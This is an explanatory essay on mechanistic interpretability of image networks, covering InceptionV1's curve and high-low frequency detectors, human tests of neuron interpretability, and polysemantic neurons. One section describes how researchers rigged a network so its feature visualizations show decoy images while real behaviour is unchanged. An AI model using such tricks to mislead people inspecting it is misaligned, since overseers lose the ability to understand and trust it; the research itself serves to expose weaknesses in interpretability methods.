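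A later essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, raises a similar complaint about the idea of features more generally. Its author, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, separates two versions of the idea that networks represent things as directions. The weak version is that they often do, and the author thinks there is now good evidence for this. The strong version is that they represent everything this way, which a long list of successful examples does little to establish. In *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*, a later comment on the essay, the author adds that people often left the feature hypothesis vague, which makes it hard to disprove.

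A defender of claim 1 can reply that a direction has to pass the same tests as a neuron. Olah and colleagues describe their seven arguments about curve detectors as a general toolkit, and most of them apply easily to directions. Researchers can optimise an image to activate a direction, rank photographs by the dot product of their activations with it, and check its response to artificial images. They can also use the glossary's formula to see what feeds into the direction and what it feeds into. The direction for the random split of 512 images would fail these tests, because it would give meaningless results on new photographs. The tests also separate good candidates from bad ones in practice, since most random directions in Bau and colleagues' experiment did not match any new concept.

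The reply works well for a particular direction that someone has proposed, but it requires more care than for a neuron, because researchers choose the direction, whereas training fixes the neurons. Ordinary dataset examples may also be too narrow a test. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons in a language model that seemed to encode one simple idea but actually encoded something far more complex. They seemed simple partly because common text datasets cover only a small range of possible English sentences, and the researchers recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets. Narrow datasets are a problem for neurons too, but a direction fitted to one dataset is more vulnerable. In the circuit tests, a direction's incoming weights are less reliable than a neuron's because of the difficulty with ReLU.

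The reply gives much weaker support to the general claim that features of this kind make up most of what a network computes. In the discussion under *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author agrees that experiments that test the strong version on its own are hard to design, and argues that finding a version that makes testable predictions should be a higher priority.

The infinite number of directions is less of a problem when someone names the property first. Finding the best direction for that property is then an ordinary fitting problem, which Fong and Vedaldi solved for more than a thousand concepts. If a network clearly relied on a property that even the best direction tracked poorly, but a more complicated function of the same neurons tracked well, that would be evidence that the property doesn't correspond to a direction. A feature that needs more than one dimension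 might be an example. Fong and Vedaldi found that linear combinations fit some kinds of concept much worse than others, though this alone doesn't show that the network uses those concepts in some other form.

The claim still has to be tested for properties that nobody has thought to name, which may be most of what a network computes. Testing it requires a method that finds directions without a predefined list of properties, so that researchers can judge those directions as strictly as Bau and colleagues judged neurons. Olah and colleagues had no such method in 2020, and sparse autoencoders were a later attempt to provide one.

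## What evidence did the essay give that features are meaningful?

Olah and colleagues hoped that studying a few neurons carefully would advance the debate over whether neurons are meaningful. Their main example was the curve detectors in layer mixed3b. Most researchers accept that networks detect edges, and curves are only slightly more complicated, which makes them a borderline case. Curves are also easy to draw, so researchers can test the neurons on as many as they like, and only four layers lie between these neurons and the pixels.

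Olah and colleagues counted ten curve detectors in mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, within its own range of orientations. They don't include neurons that use curves to detect something larger, such as a circle or a spiral, or neurons that respond to lines and sharp corners.

To say that one of these neurons "detects curves" can mean several things, and the team's follow-up article on the ten neurons separates four of them:

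- curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves
- it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures
- it has no unrelated second function
- the ten neurons together cover every orientation

The hardest of these to establish is that the neurons have no second function, because there is always some kind of image that nobody has tried. The first four of the essay's seven arguments are about how the neurons respond to images, and the other three are about the weights.

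### How the neurons respond to images

Zoom In reports that feature visualization, which optimises an image to activate a neuron, produces curves for each of the ten neurons. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to the curve itself rather than to the clock or wheel that contains it. Optimising for sets of images that differed from one another as much as possible still produced curves. If a neuron responded about as strongly to something unrelated, it would probably have appeared in those images.

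The method finds only the extremes, so it could still miss a weaker second response. The optimised images also show short lines sticking out from the curve at right angles, which the researchers can't fully explain. The network may have learned these from wheel spokes and the marks around clock faces, or they may be a side effect of how it builds its curve detectors. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared such images to variable names in a computer program. The images are useful labels and carry some causal evidence, but they are not decisive.

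Dataset examples show what happens below the extremes. The table describes the images that the team sampled for 3b:379.

| Sum before ReLU | What the images typically show |
|---|---|
| strongly positive | curves much like the optimised image |
| weakly positive | imperfect curves: too flat, or at a slightly wrong angle |
| near zero | straight lines, no arcs at all, or curves about 45 degrees off |
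| strongly negative | curves more than 45 degrees off |

This is the orderly pattern we would expect of a curve detector. Because anyone who looks at images already sorted by activation may see the order they hope for, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve, and these labels separated cleanly by activation.

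Some images that he had labelled as having no curve still made the neuron fire. For these, the team made pictures of the mixed3a neurons that had contributed to the response, and in many cases the pictures showed faint curves. He may well have missed these curves when labelling, but the pictures are weaker evidence of that than they seem. Many of the neurons that feed a curve detector respond to lines and small curves themselves, so a picture built from them would tend to contain curves even if the photograph had none.

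Strong responses are also very rare, since even in the 11% of cases where the neuron fires, it usually fires weakly. A sceptic could say that its behaviour on clear curves hardly matters, since it spends so little of its time on them. The team answered by weighting each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, which gives its contribution to the neuron's average (or expected) activation:

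contribution = activation × probability of that activation

Suppose that out of 1,000 patches, a neuron has an activation of 20 on 100 of them and 400 on another 10. The weak responses add up to 2,000 and the strong ones to 4,000, so the strong responses make up two-thirds of the total even though they are a tenth as common.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Labelling errors surely explain some of it, since the labelling missed many faint curves. But 45% is a lot to attribute to error, and this figure alone would not rule out a weak second function.

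Photographs contain many things at once, so the team also tested the neurons on synthetic examples. They wrote a program that drew curves of any orientation and radius, then recorded each neuron's response. The best drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. The drawings contain no clock, wheel or cup, so nothing that usually appears with a curve can explain the response. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

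The neurons respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. This could be a weak form of curve detection, since a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, or the neurons could respond to almost any shape at the right angle. To find out, the team drew sharp corners and rounded them in stages. The strongest response rose at each stage. This is strong evidence against the second explanation, although it doesn't rule out responses to shapes that the team didn't test.

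When the team plotted the responses to the same drawings against orientation and radius, thin streaks in the plot showed that a change in a curve too small for a person to notice could shift the response by several standard deviations. The team called the neurons fragile, and found the same problem as early as conv2d1, in neurons that detect edges. They had varied only orientation and radius in a simple drawing, and suspected that changes to individual pixels could have much worse effects. So the description "3b:379 detects curves" predicts the neuron's typical response well, but its response to a particular image less reliably. The essay allows meaningful features to be noisy, but anyone who wants to use these neurons to predict what the network will do needs to know how noisy they are.

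To test joint tuning, the team gradually rotated photographs that excite one of the neurons. As that neuron's response fell, the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. The neurons are rotated versions of the same detector. Their responses would be hard to explain if they were ten separate detectors for different curved things, such as one for the rims of clocks and another for the handles of cups.

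The essay says that the curve detectors together cover the full 360 degrees. The follow-up article shows that this is only roughly true, since the orientations they respond to have two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes further curve detectors, found with sparse autoencoders, that fill several of the gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the individual detectors as slices of a single continuous representation of orientation.

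### What the weights show

In the argument from implementation, Olah and colleagues use the network's weights to work out how it builds a curve detector from the layer below. This argument is appealing because researchers can never test a neuron on every image, but the neuron has a finite number of weights, so in principle someone can check every way it might fire.

The later curve detectors get most of their important inputs from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. The weights from one early curve detector to one later detector form a 5 × 5 grid. When the two have the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along a curve of that orientation, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. Here is an invented grid of the weights from an early detector of small arches to a later arch detector.

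| | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Upper | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Middle | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Lower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the bias is −5 and a large arch in the image makes the early detector output 1 at each of the five positions where the weight is 3. The sum is 15 − 5 = 10, so the later neuron fires. A single small arch at the top gives 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into zero. Five small arches in a straight line along the upper row give 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, which the bias lowers to −2, so the neuron doesn't fire unless the pieces of curve are themselves arranged along a curve.

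In the trained network, several early detectors contribute at once. A detector with a slightly tilted orientation often has its largest weights on the side of the curve that it matches best. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve. These negative weights may explain why curve detectors in mixed3b don't respond to curves facing the opposite way, while those in mixed3a respond to them weakly.

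The pattern of weights rotates from one curve detector to the next, along with the orientation of the curve. This would be a strange coincidence if the neurons detected something other than curves.

Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing. But they also say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, and this limits the argument more than it might seem, because small weights can add up. A curve detector of this kind has thousands of weights. If all the inputs fire at 1, a thousand weights of 0.01 contribute as much as a single weight of 10. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that nobody knows how much the long tail of small weights matters, and that reading all of them soon becomes impractical. A complete check is possible in principle, but the team read the large weights and left most of the small ones.

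Another problem is that each interpretation of the weights relies on an interpretation of the neurons in the layer below. When this came up in his talk, Olah answered that one can keep tracing back to the input, though it takes a great deal of work. This is a reasonable answer for the curve detectors, which have few layers below them, but it would be much less convincing for a neuron near the top of the network.

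Zoom In also argues from how later layers use the curve detectors. The later neurons with large weights from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and the weights are arranged as expected for detecting those shapes. This makes it unlikely that the network detects curves without using them, though the weights alone don't show how much the curve detectors affect the network's final output.

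Evidence from how later neurons use a feature is only as reliable as the description of those neurons, which can be a matter of judgement. Neuron 4a:406 at first looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with confusing extra responses at two other angles. Photographs suggested it was better described as responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The team called it a tilted circle detector and used it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be in the layer where features shift from abstract shapes to objects.

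*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives some independent support to the idea that networks assemble round shapes from oriented curves. It took a neuron in AlexNet that seemed to detect concentric circles and removed connections, keeping the ones that preserved the neuron's response to chosen arcs. After pruning, the neuron still responded to arcs of different sizes but was no longer sensitive to arcs at other rotations. The neuron therefore seems to depend on different weights for differently rotated parts of a circle, as we would expect if its inputs were oriented curve detectors.

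### Writing the circuit by hand

The last and most demanding of the seven arguments is that if researchers understand how the network detects curves, they should be able to set the weights by hand and get a working curve detector without any training.

Olah describes a small Python program that did this for hundreds of neurons across five layers. He built the original version and Cammarata expanded it. Detectors of short edges feed detectors of longer lines and small curves, which feed the final curve detectors. At each stage, positive weights lie along the shape that the next neuron should detect. The program could be small because the weights are symmetric. Detectors for different orientations are rotated copies of one another, so a person only has to work out one of them. This cuts what they have to understand by a factor of about 50.

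In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then gave the hand-written and trained neurons the same synthetic curves. The hand-written neurons' responses approximated those of the trained neurons across a range of radii and orientations.

This result partly addresses the worry about small weights. If detecting curves had depended on thousands of tiny weights that nobody had read, a program based on the large-scale pattern should have failed. It is also easy, when looking at weights, to accept an explanation that sounds complete but leaves out a step. The result guards against this mistake because a program with a missing step doesn't work.

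*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) uses the study as an example of how explainable AI (XAI) can explain neural networks in terms of mechanisms. On this account, drawn from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience, scientists take a system apart, work out what each part does, and sometimes put the parts back together in a model. The hand-written circuit is that last step, which is optional. Many good explanations in biology stop before it because nobody can build the organ being studied.

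But a reconstruction shows only that an algorithm can produce the behaviour, and a different algorithm might produce it too. The argument that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm relies on the resemblance between the reconstructed and trained weights, so it still depends on interpreting the trained weights. The comparison also used drawings of curves, so a trained neuron could match its replacement on every drawing and still have a second, unrelated function.

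The hand-written detectors were also less robust to colours and textures than the trained ones. The trained network does something extra to find curves in real photographs, and at least some of the weights that the team couldn't explain may serve that purpose. So the researchers understood the geometry of curve detection well enough to reproduce it, but they understood less well how the network detects curves despite differences in texture and lighting.

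### A feature that nobody predicted

One drawback of the curve detectors as evidence is that researchers may have expected to find them. Neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals, and anyone might well have guessed that a vision network would detect curves. If researchers tend to find what they expect, they would have reported curve detectors even if that description was not quite right.

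High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail beside a smooth area. Hair, feathers and printed text have a high spatial frequency because light and dark alternate within a few pixels, while a blurred wall has a low one. Olah and colleagues came across these neurons while working through the early layers of InceptionV1, and say that the detectors confused them at first but seemed simple afterwards. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) identifies fifteen of them in the layer mixed3a.

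Such a neuron is useful because a camera focused on an object often blurs the background, so a sudden change from fine detail to smoothness is a clue that the object has ended, even if the colours on both sides are similar. The photographs that excite these neurons include ones of the feathers on a hummingbird's head and the metal lattice of a microphone, both against blurred backgrounds. But the neurons also fire for the text of a watermark, where no object ends, because they respond to the change in detail rather than to the boundary itself.

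The team tested this description much as it had tested the curve detectors. It generated artificial patterns with a finer texture on one side than on the other, and varied the angle of the dividing line and the difference between the textures. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

Zoom In found that the network builds high-low frequency detectors with different orientations by arranging lower neurons that have no orientation, rather than by using lower neurons that already have one. The largest weights to all these detectors come from the same two groups of neurons in conv2d2, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. In a given detector, for example, one group has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, while the other group has the reverse. Rotating this arrangement gives a detector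 for another orientation.

To check that the two groups were real, the team used a mathematical method that summarises a large table of weights as a few recurring patterns. It produced two weighted combinations of conv2d2 neurons. On artificial textures, one responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and rotating the texture made little difference to either. These combinations are directions in the sense of claim 1. They also suggest a way to choose directions without starting from a human concept, which is to look for the combinations that the next layer's weights rely on.

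The fit isn't perfect. Neuron conv2d2:181 seems to detect contrasts between textures and so already has a spatial structure, yet it is weighted like an ordinary high-frequency input. InceptionV1 may also have made the two patterns unusually clear, because it routes the connections between these layers through a small number of channels. But the team recovered similar patterns from networks without this bottleneck.

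The next layer, mixed3b, uses the high-low frequency detectors mainly to help find the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty mixed3b neurons with the greatest total weight from these detectors, eight took part in detecting boundaries of some kind. One of them, 3b:345, responds to vertical boundaries. It has positive weights from high-low frequency detectors along a vertical line, and it makes little difference which side has the detail. It also receives input from neurons that respond to edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Other neurons use negative weights from the detectors as a sign that a surface should continue without a break.

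Neuron 3b:345 also shows how multiplying weights across layers can hide a connection. Suppose that *L* and *R* are the amounts of fine detail on the left and right of a patch. One high-low frequency detector computes max(0, *L* − *R*), another computes max(0, *R* − *L*), and the boundary detector adds them. If *L* is 1 and *R* is 0, the total is 1 + 0 = 1. To see how distant neurons interact, researchers often multiply the weights through both layers and ignore ReLU. Here that gives (*L* − *R*) + (*R* − *L*) = 0, whatever the image contains. *Visualizing Weights* reports that this cancellation makes 3b:345 appear unconnected to fine detail two layers back, although the neuron depends on it.

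The high-low frequency detectors are stronger evidence for the general claim than another set of expected neurons would be. One objection to claim 1 is that people read their own categories into a network. But researchers could hardly read in a category that none of them had in mind, though they could mistakenly report curve detectors this way. Another objection is that people may be able to understand only the few neurons that happen to match their intuitions, but the researchers understood this whole family even though it didn't match theirs.

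When people describe an unexpected feature after seeing the images, they can make the description fit those images. Testing the description on artificial patterns was therefore important, because those patterns had played no part in forming it. Nobody had anticipated this feature, but it can be described in one sentence, so its discovery provides little evidence about features that can't be described at all.

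Olah and colleagues concluded, fairly cautiously, that curves cause the curve detectors to fire, that each neuron responds to its own range of angles, and that anything else that excites them is either rare or has a weaker effect. The seven arguments support this conclusion, and they are stronger together than any one is alone. The two families contain 25 neurons, in a network with about 10,000, and both are in its early layers. The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. In later layers, some of the same tests are harder to run (artificial images of a dog's head from every angle require a 3D model), and the researchers relied more on feature visualization, photographs and weights.

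## Are most neurons understandable?

Based on thousands of hours of study, Olah and colleagues believed that in "the typical case" a neuron, or sometimes another direction in activation space, is understandable. Their three main examples (curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and a dog-head detector) can't be used to judge what is typical, because the team picked them as good illustrations.

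The number of hours spent studying neurons is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the team had spent 5,000 hours on about 10,000 neurons, that would average half an hour per neuron, and the ten curve detectors alone took months.

### A catalogue of the first 1,056 neurons

Later in 2020 the Circuits team published a catalogue of every neuron in the first five layers of InceptionV1, from conv2d0 to mixed3b. It grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network. The team looked at optimised images, dataset examples and the connections to neighbouring layers, then grouped neurons that seemed to detect variations of the same thing into families. In conv2d2, they classed about a quarter of the neurons as line detectors.

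This is a much broader sample than three examples, but the team acknowledged that they had studied it unevenly. Some neurons have whole articles about them, while many others got only a few minutes of inspection. The researchers suspected that some of the families were real groupings in the network, but others were categories made for convenience or ones in which they had little confidence.

The hardest layer to understand was mixed3b, which has 480 of the 1,056 neurons. Many of them had no simple description in terms of lines, colours or textures, but were not yet specific to any object. Some seemed to be partly developed detectors for parts of animals, but still responded to many other things. This difficulty arose even though the team had started with the early layers partly because they are the easiest to study. The later layers, which contain roughly nine-tenths of the network's neurons,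 may be harder still, or they may be easier because their neurons respond to whole objects.

The team also found that its descriptions often differed from the labels that Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues' method of matching neurons to labelled concepts, would assign. For example, Network Dissection matched neuron 372 in mixed3b best to cats, but the team thought it detected whiskers pointing left. A count of neurons that someone has described would include this neuron under either description, even though at least one of them is wrong or too loose.

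### The sceptics of 2018 to 2020

Some of the sceptical researchers cited in Zoom In accept that networks have neurons with recognisable meanings, but question whether those neurons matter. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues switched off units in trained networks and measured how much accuracy the networks lost. They compared this loss with each unit's class selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one class of image than to the others. They found that selective units were no more important than unselective ones.

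A defender of Zoom In could reply that class selectivity is a poor measure of whether a neuron is understandable. A curve detector fires for clocks, cups and wheels, so it has low class selectivity even though its meaning is clear. Average accuracy can also hide damage to a few classes out of a thousand. But the result shows that a neuron can look meaningful without being important, which is a difficulty for the claim that features are the fundamental unit. The reply about curve detectors would be stronger with evidence of how removing them affects the network's answers.

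Other sceptics doubted that networks recognise objects the way descriptions like "wheel detector" suggest. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly identified the images by shape, while the networks, including GoogLeNet, mostly classified them by texture.

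This is a problem for some descriptions of neurons but not for the idea that neurons are understandable. Neuron 4a:143 responds to the texture of fur, and "fur" is as clear a description as "ear". Also, the experiment tested the network's final answer, which can give little weight to a shape that the middle layers detect. But the experiment is a good reason to distrust descriptions of later neurons as object detectors when the evidence is a set of photographs in which shape and texture occur together.

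In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that processes small patches of a photograph separately and adds up the evidence from each, ignoring how the patches are arranged. It classified ImageNet images surprisingly well, so a high ImageNet score doesn't prove that a network has learned how the parts of an object fit together.

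The result shows what is enough for the task, which may differ from what InceptionV1 does. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, and that its detectors for a head with a neck respond to the head being on the correct side. They pointed out that the network could have detected just a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The weights are good evidence that it computes the arrangement of these parts, but they don't show how much its final answers depend on that arrangement.

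Networks may also rely on patterns that people can't see, which would be more troubling for claim 1. Changing an image in ways too small for a person to see can change a network's answer, which suggests that the network is sensitive to something other than visible curves and ears. Nobody could put such a pattern into words, so it would not be a meaningful feature in the essay's sense. Curve detectors are also sensitive to imperceptible changes in a drawing, which suggests that even well-understood neurons respond partly to such patterns.

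A few months after Zoom In, Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition and tested too few falsifiable hypotheses. They gave the interest in selective neurons as one example. The tests of the curve detectors met their standard, but Zoom In's claim that the typical neuron is understandable had no comparable test.

### Can people predict what a neuron responds to?

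Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran such a test on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In the main version, participants saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that excited it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, and chose the one they thought excited it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

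In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% of the time when they were optimised images. With no examples, their accuracy was close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with optimised images, and those who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't.

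The researchers also compared neurons chosen for being easy to interpret with neurons chosen at random. Participants did slightly better on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that the neurons in published articles are not much easier to interpret than most, although ten participants are too few to rule out a modest difference.

These scores are high, but Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the test easy because they wanted to measure the best that people could do. A participant can pass by noticing that photographs look alike, without being able to say what the neuron detects. The researchers were often surprised that people had found the right answer. A neuron with two unrelated meanings could also score well. If the examples for the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55 included both animals and vehicles, a participant shown a new car would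 only have to match it to the other cars.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to nine networks. They expected that larger networks might be easier to understand, because fewer features have to share a neuron when there are more neurons. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network with 89 million. Some were trained on ImageNet alone and others on 400 million images from the web.

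The researchers picked 84 neurons at random from each network and showed each neuron to 30 people. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 participants, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. When the examples were photographs, people scored about 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs scored somewhat worse. This fits GoogLeNet's reputation for unusually clear neurons, but the differences were mostly small and not significant, so the reputation may come in large part from the attention the network has received.

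They then made the task harder for two of the newer networks by taking the new photographs from less extreme points in each neuron's range, beginning at the 99th percentile instead of the very top, while keeping the examples the same. Scores fell sharply even at this first step, and with optimised images as examples they fell almost to chance. The neurons that people had found easiest before were not always easy in the harder task.

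One possible explanation is that a neuron might respond to one kind of thing at the top of its range and to something else just below. This would tend to produce separate peaks in the distribution of activations, but the researchers looked for them and found a single smooth peak. That result doesn't rule out a mixture of meanings, but it isn't evidence of one.

The fall matters because "understandable" could mean several things. The typical neuron in these networks is understandable if that means people can recognise what excites it most, but most neurons probably aren't if it means people can predict their ordinary behaviour from a page of examples. Olah and colleagues meant that a researcher who also studies the weights can work out what the neuron does, which no experiment with short trials can test. A specialist with a month to spend might still understand a neuron that members of the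 public couldn't after seeing 18 images. But nobody can spend a month on each of 10,000 neurons, so this third meaning is very hard to check for the typical neuron.

### Replacing people with a program

The cost of human participants limits the other experiments too. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every neuron in GoogLeNet, about 7,000 by their count, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed replacing the participants in this test with a program that measures how similar two images look. This made it practical to score directions as well as neurons.

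In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed a program of this kind and checked it closely against people. For each of the two new photographs, the program calculates the average similarity to the exciting examples and subtracts the average similarity to the opposite ones. If photograph P has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, and photograph Q has 0.4 and 0.5, the differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the program picks P. The wider the gap between the two differences, the higher the probability it gives to its pick. A neuron's score is the average probability that the program gives to the right answer over 20 such choices.

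The program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for individual neurons. Because human scores are noisy, the researchers estimated that even a perfect method would reach only about 0.82. They then used the program to find the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in GoogLeNet and in the newer network ResNet-50, and asked 236 people to try them. The average predicted score was 0.99 for the easiest GoogLeNet neurons and 0.63 for the hardest, and the human results were close.

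Almost anyone can match some GoogLeNet neurons to the right photograph, but for others people do little better than guessing. Few neurons are that difficult, since the 42 hardest make up less than 1% of the network. By the program's measure, across more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. If human judgements follow the same pattern, a claim about how understandable the typical InceptionV1 neuron is may be too optimistic for the networks that have replaced it.

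Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the examples that strongly excite each neuron with images from the middle of its range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. Participants should have dropped to chance, 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, apparently because the images that excited the neuron least let them rule out one of the answers.

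The earlier scores therefore overstate how well people understood the neurons, and by different amounts for different networks. ResNet-50 had scored 83% to the transformer's 80%, but the transformer comes out ahead if we measure each score from its new baseline. Colin and colleagues didn't run this control on GoogLeNet, only on two other networks, so GoogLeNet's lead over newer designs is less certain than it looked.

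The researchers replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not answer by elimination. Participants saw examples with a feature's active regions highlighted, then either clicked where they expected it to fire in a new photograph or described it in their own words. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders in the last layer of six vision transformers, and the researchers chose the ones that contributed most to the networks' predictions. After quality checks, they had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

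The clicking scores ran from 71 to 86 on a scale where 50 means clicking on a spot with average activation, so people could usually find the right region. A network trained in the traditional way on labelled images scored highest, above four large general-purpose models of about the same size. Accuracy on standard vision tasks did not predict the scores, though with only six networks a moderate relationship would be hard to detect.

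Participants felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, yet it had the lowest clicking score of the six models. Feeling that you understand a feature therefore doesn't reliably mean you can predict it. Experienced researchers may be better judges than paid volunteers, but the essay's claim about the typical neuron rests on researchers' impressions. The claim would be safer if the researchers had recorded and scored their predictions.

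### Can feature visualization mislead?

For many of the neurons in the catalogue, researchers did little more than look at the optimised image and some photographs, so it matters how reliable the optimised images are. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who controls a network can make these images show whatever they like.

They exploited the fact that optimisation starts from random noise, so every image along the way looks unlike a photograph. They trained a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an artificial image, and used it to switch a neuron between two sources. To see how this works, let *F* be the activation of a feather neuron, *D* that of a doughnut neuron, *E* the classifier's output and *k* a very large number. The added neurons compute

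*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)

*C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

Here are the results with *k* = 100, for images that give either *D* or *F* an activation of 5.

| Image | *E* | *D* | *F* | *B* | *C* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| photograph of feathers | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| photograph of a doughnut | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| artificial image of feathers | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
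| artificial image of a doughnut | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that one neuron detects feathers in photographs but its optimised image shows a doughnut. When they altered the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in this way, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a variation of the method, they made neurons' optimised images show the Mona Lisa. Their second method doesn't need a classifier to tell optimised images from photographs. Optimised images usually excite a neuron far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until activations exceed the natural range. This gave all 512 neurons in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same optimised image, with no change in accuracy.

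Nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues studied, and ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce a mechanism that deceives researchers. The tricks show that a neuron can behave differently on optimised images than on photographs. To find out whether this happens in a normal network, Geirhos and colleagues studied the output neurons of an unaltered InceptionV1. Each of these neurons stands for one class, so what it should respond to is already known. They tested whether an optimised image for a class activates the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of that class do.

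The similarity scale is set so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimised images scored around 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, where an optimised cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such an image to explain how the network recognises a cat. The researchers ran the check on output neurons, so the problem applies less directly to a neuron like the curve detector 3b:379, which has only four layers below it. The results of Borowski and colleagues also limit this doubt. People used optimised images to pick the right photograph 82% of the time, which they could not have done if the images had no connection with how InceptionV1 handles photographs.

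Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well anyone can predict a neuron's activations from its extremes. If a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10 and we have only the images that produce those two values, we can guess 5 for every other image and never be wrong by more than 5. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any rule there is a function with the same two extremes for which the error is at least 5. A better guarantee requires very strong assumptions, such as that the function is a straight line with a single input.

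The proof concerns the worst case, and trained neurons may be far more regular than the functions for which the rule fails. It also covers only inferences from the inputs that activate a neuron most and least. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, as Olah and colleagues also advise. Someone who catalogues a neuron after a few minutes' inspection has much less evidence for correcting a misleading image than the team had for the curve detectors.

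## What is a polysemantic neuron, and why is it a problem for the claim?

A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things. The best-known example, 4e:55 in InceptionV1, appeared in *Feature Visualization* more than two years before *Zoom In*. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used an optimiser to generate several different images that excited the neuron, and the images showed cats, foxes and cars. They called such neurons "strange mixtures of ideas". *Zoom In* describes the same neuron as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. This list omits foxes and adds cat legs, so even people who knew the neuron well divided up its meanings differently.

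A single optimised image would probably have hidden the mixture, because the optimiser usually produces one kind of picture. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) found that even when they started from a blend of two photographs, such as an ostrich's head against the sky and ostriches far off on a plain, the optimiser often turned it into one scene or the other. For 4e:55 it might have produced only a cat, which would have given viewers no reason to suspect that the neuron also responds to cars.

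### The diversity term

*Feature Visualization* gets round this by optimising several images together and adding a diversity term, which lowers the score when the images resemble one another. The term compares the images by their Gram matrices. For each pair of channels *i* and *j* in a layer, an image's Gram matrix records how strongly the two fire in the same places:

*G*ᵢⱼ = sum over all positions of (activation of *i*) × (activation of *j*)

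The sum runs over all positions, so moving a cat from one side of the picture to the other makes little difference. The similarity of two matrices is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common. The diversity term is the negative of the sum of these similarities, counting each pair of images twice.

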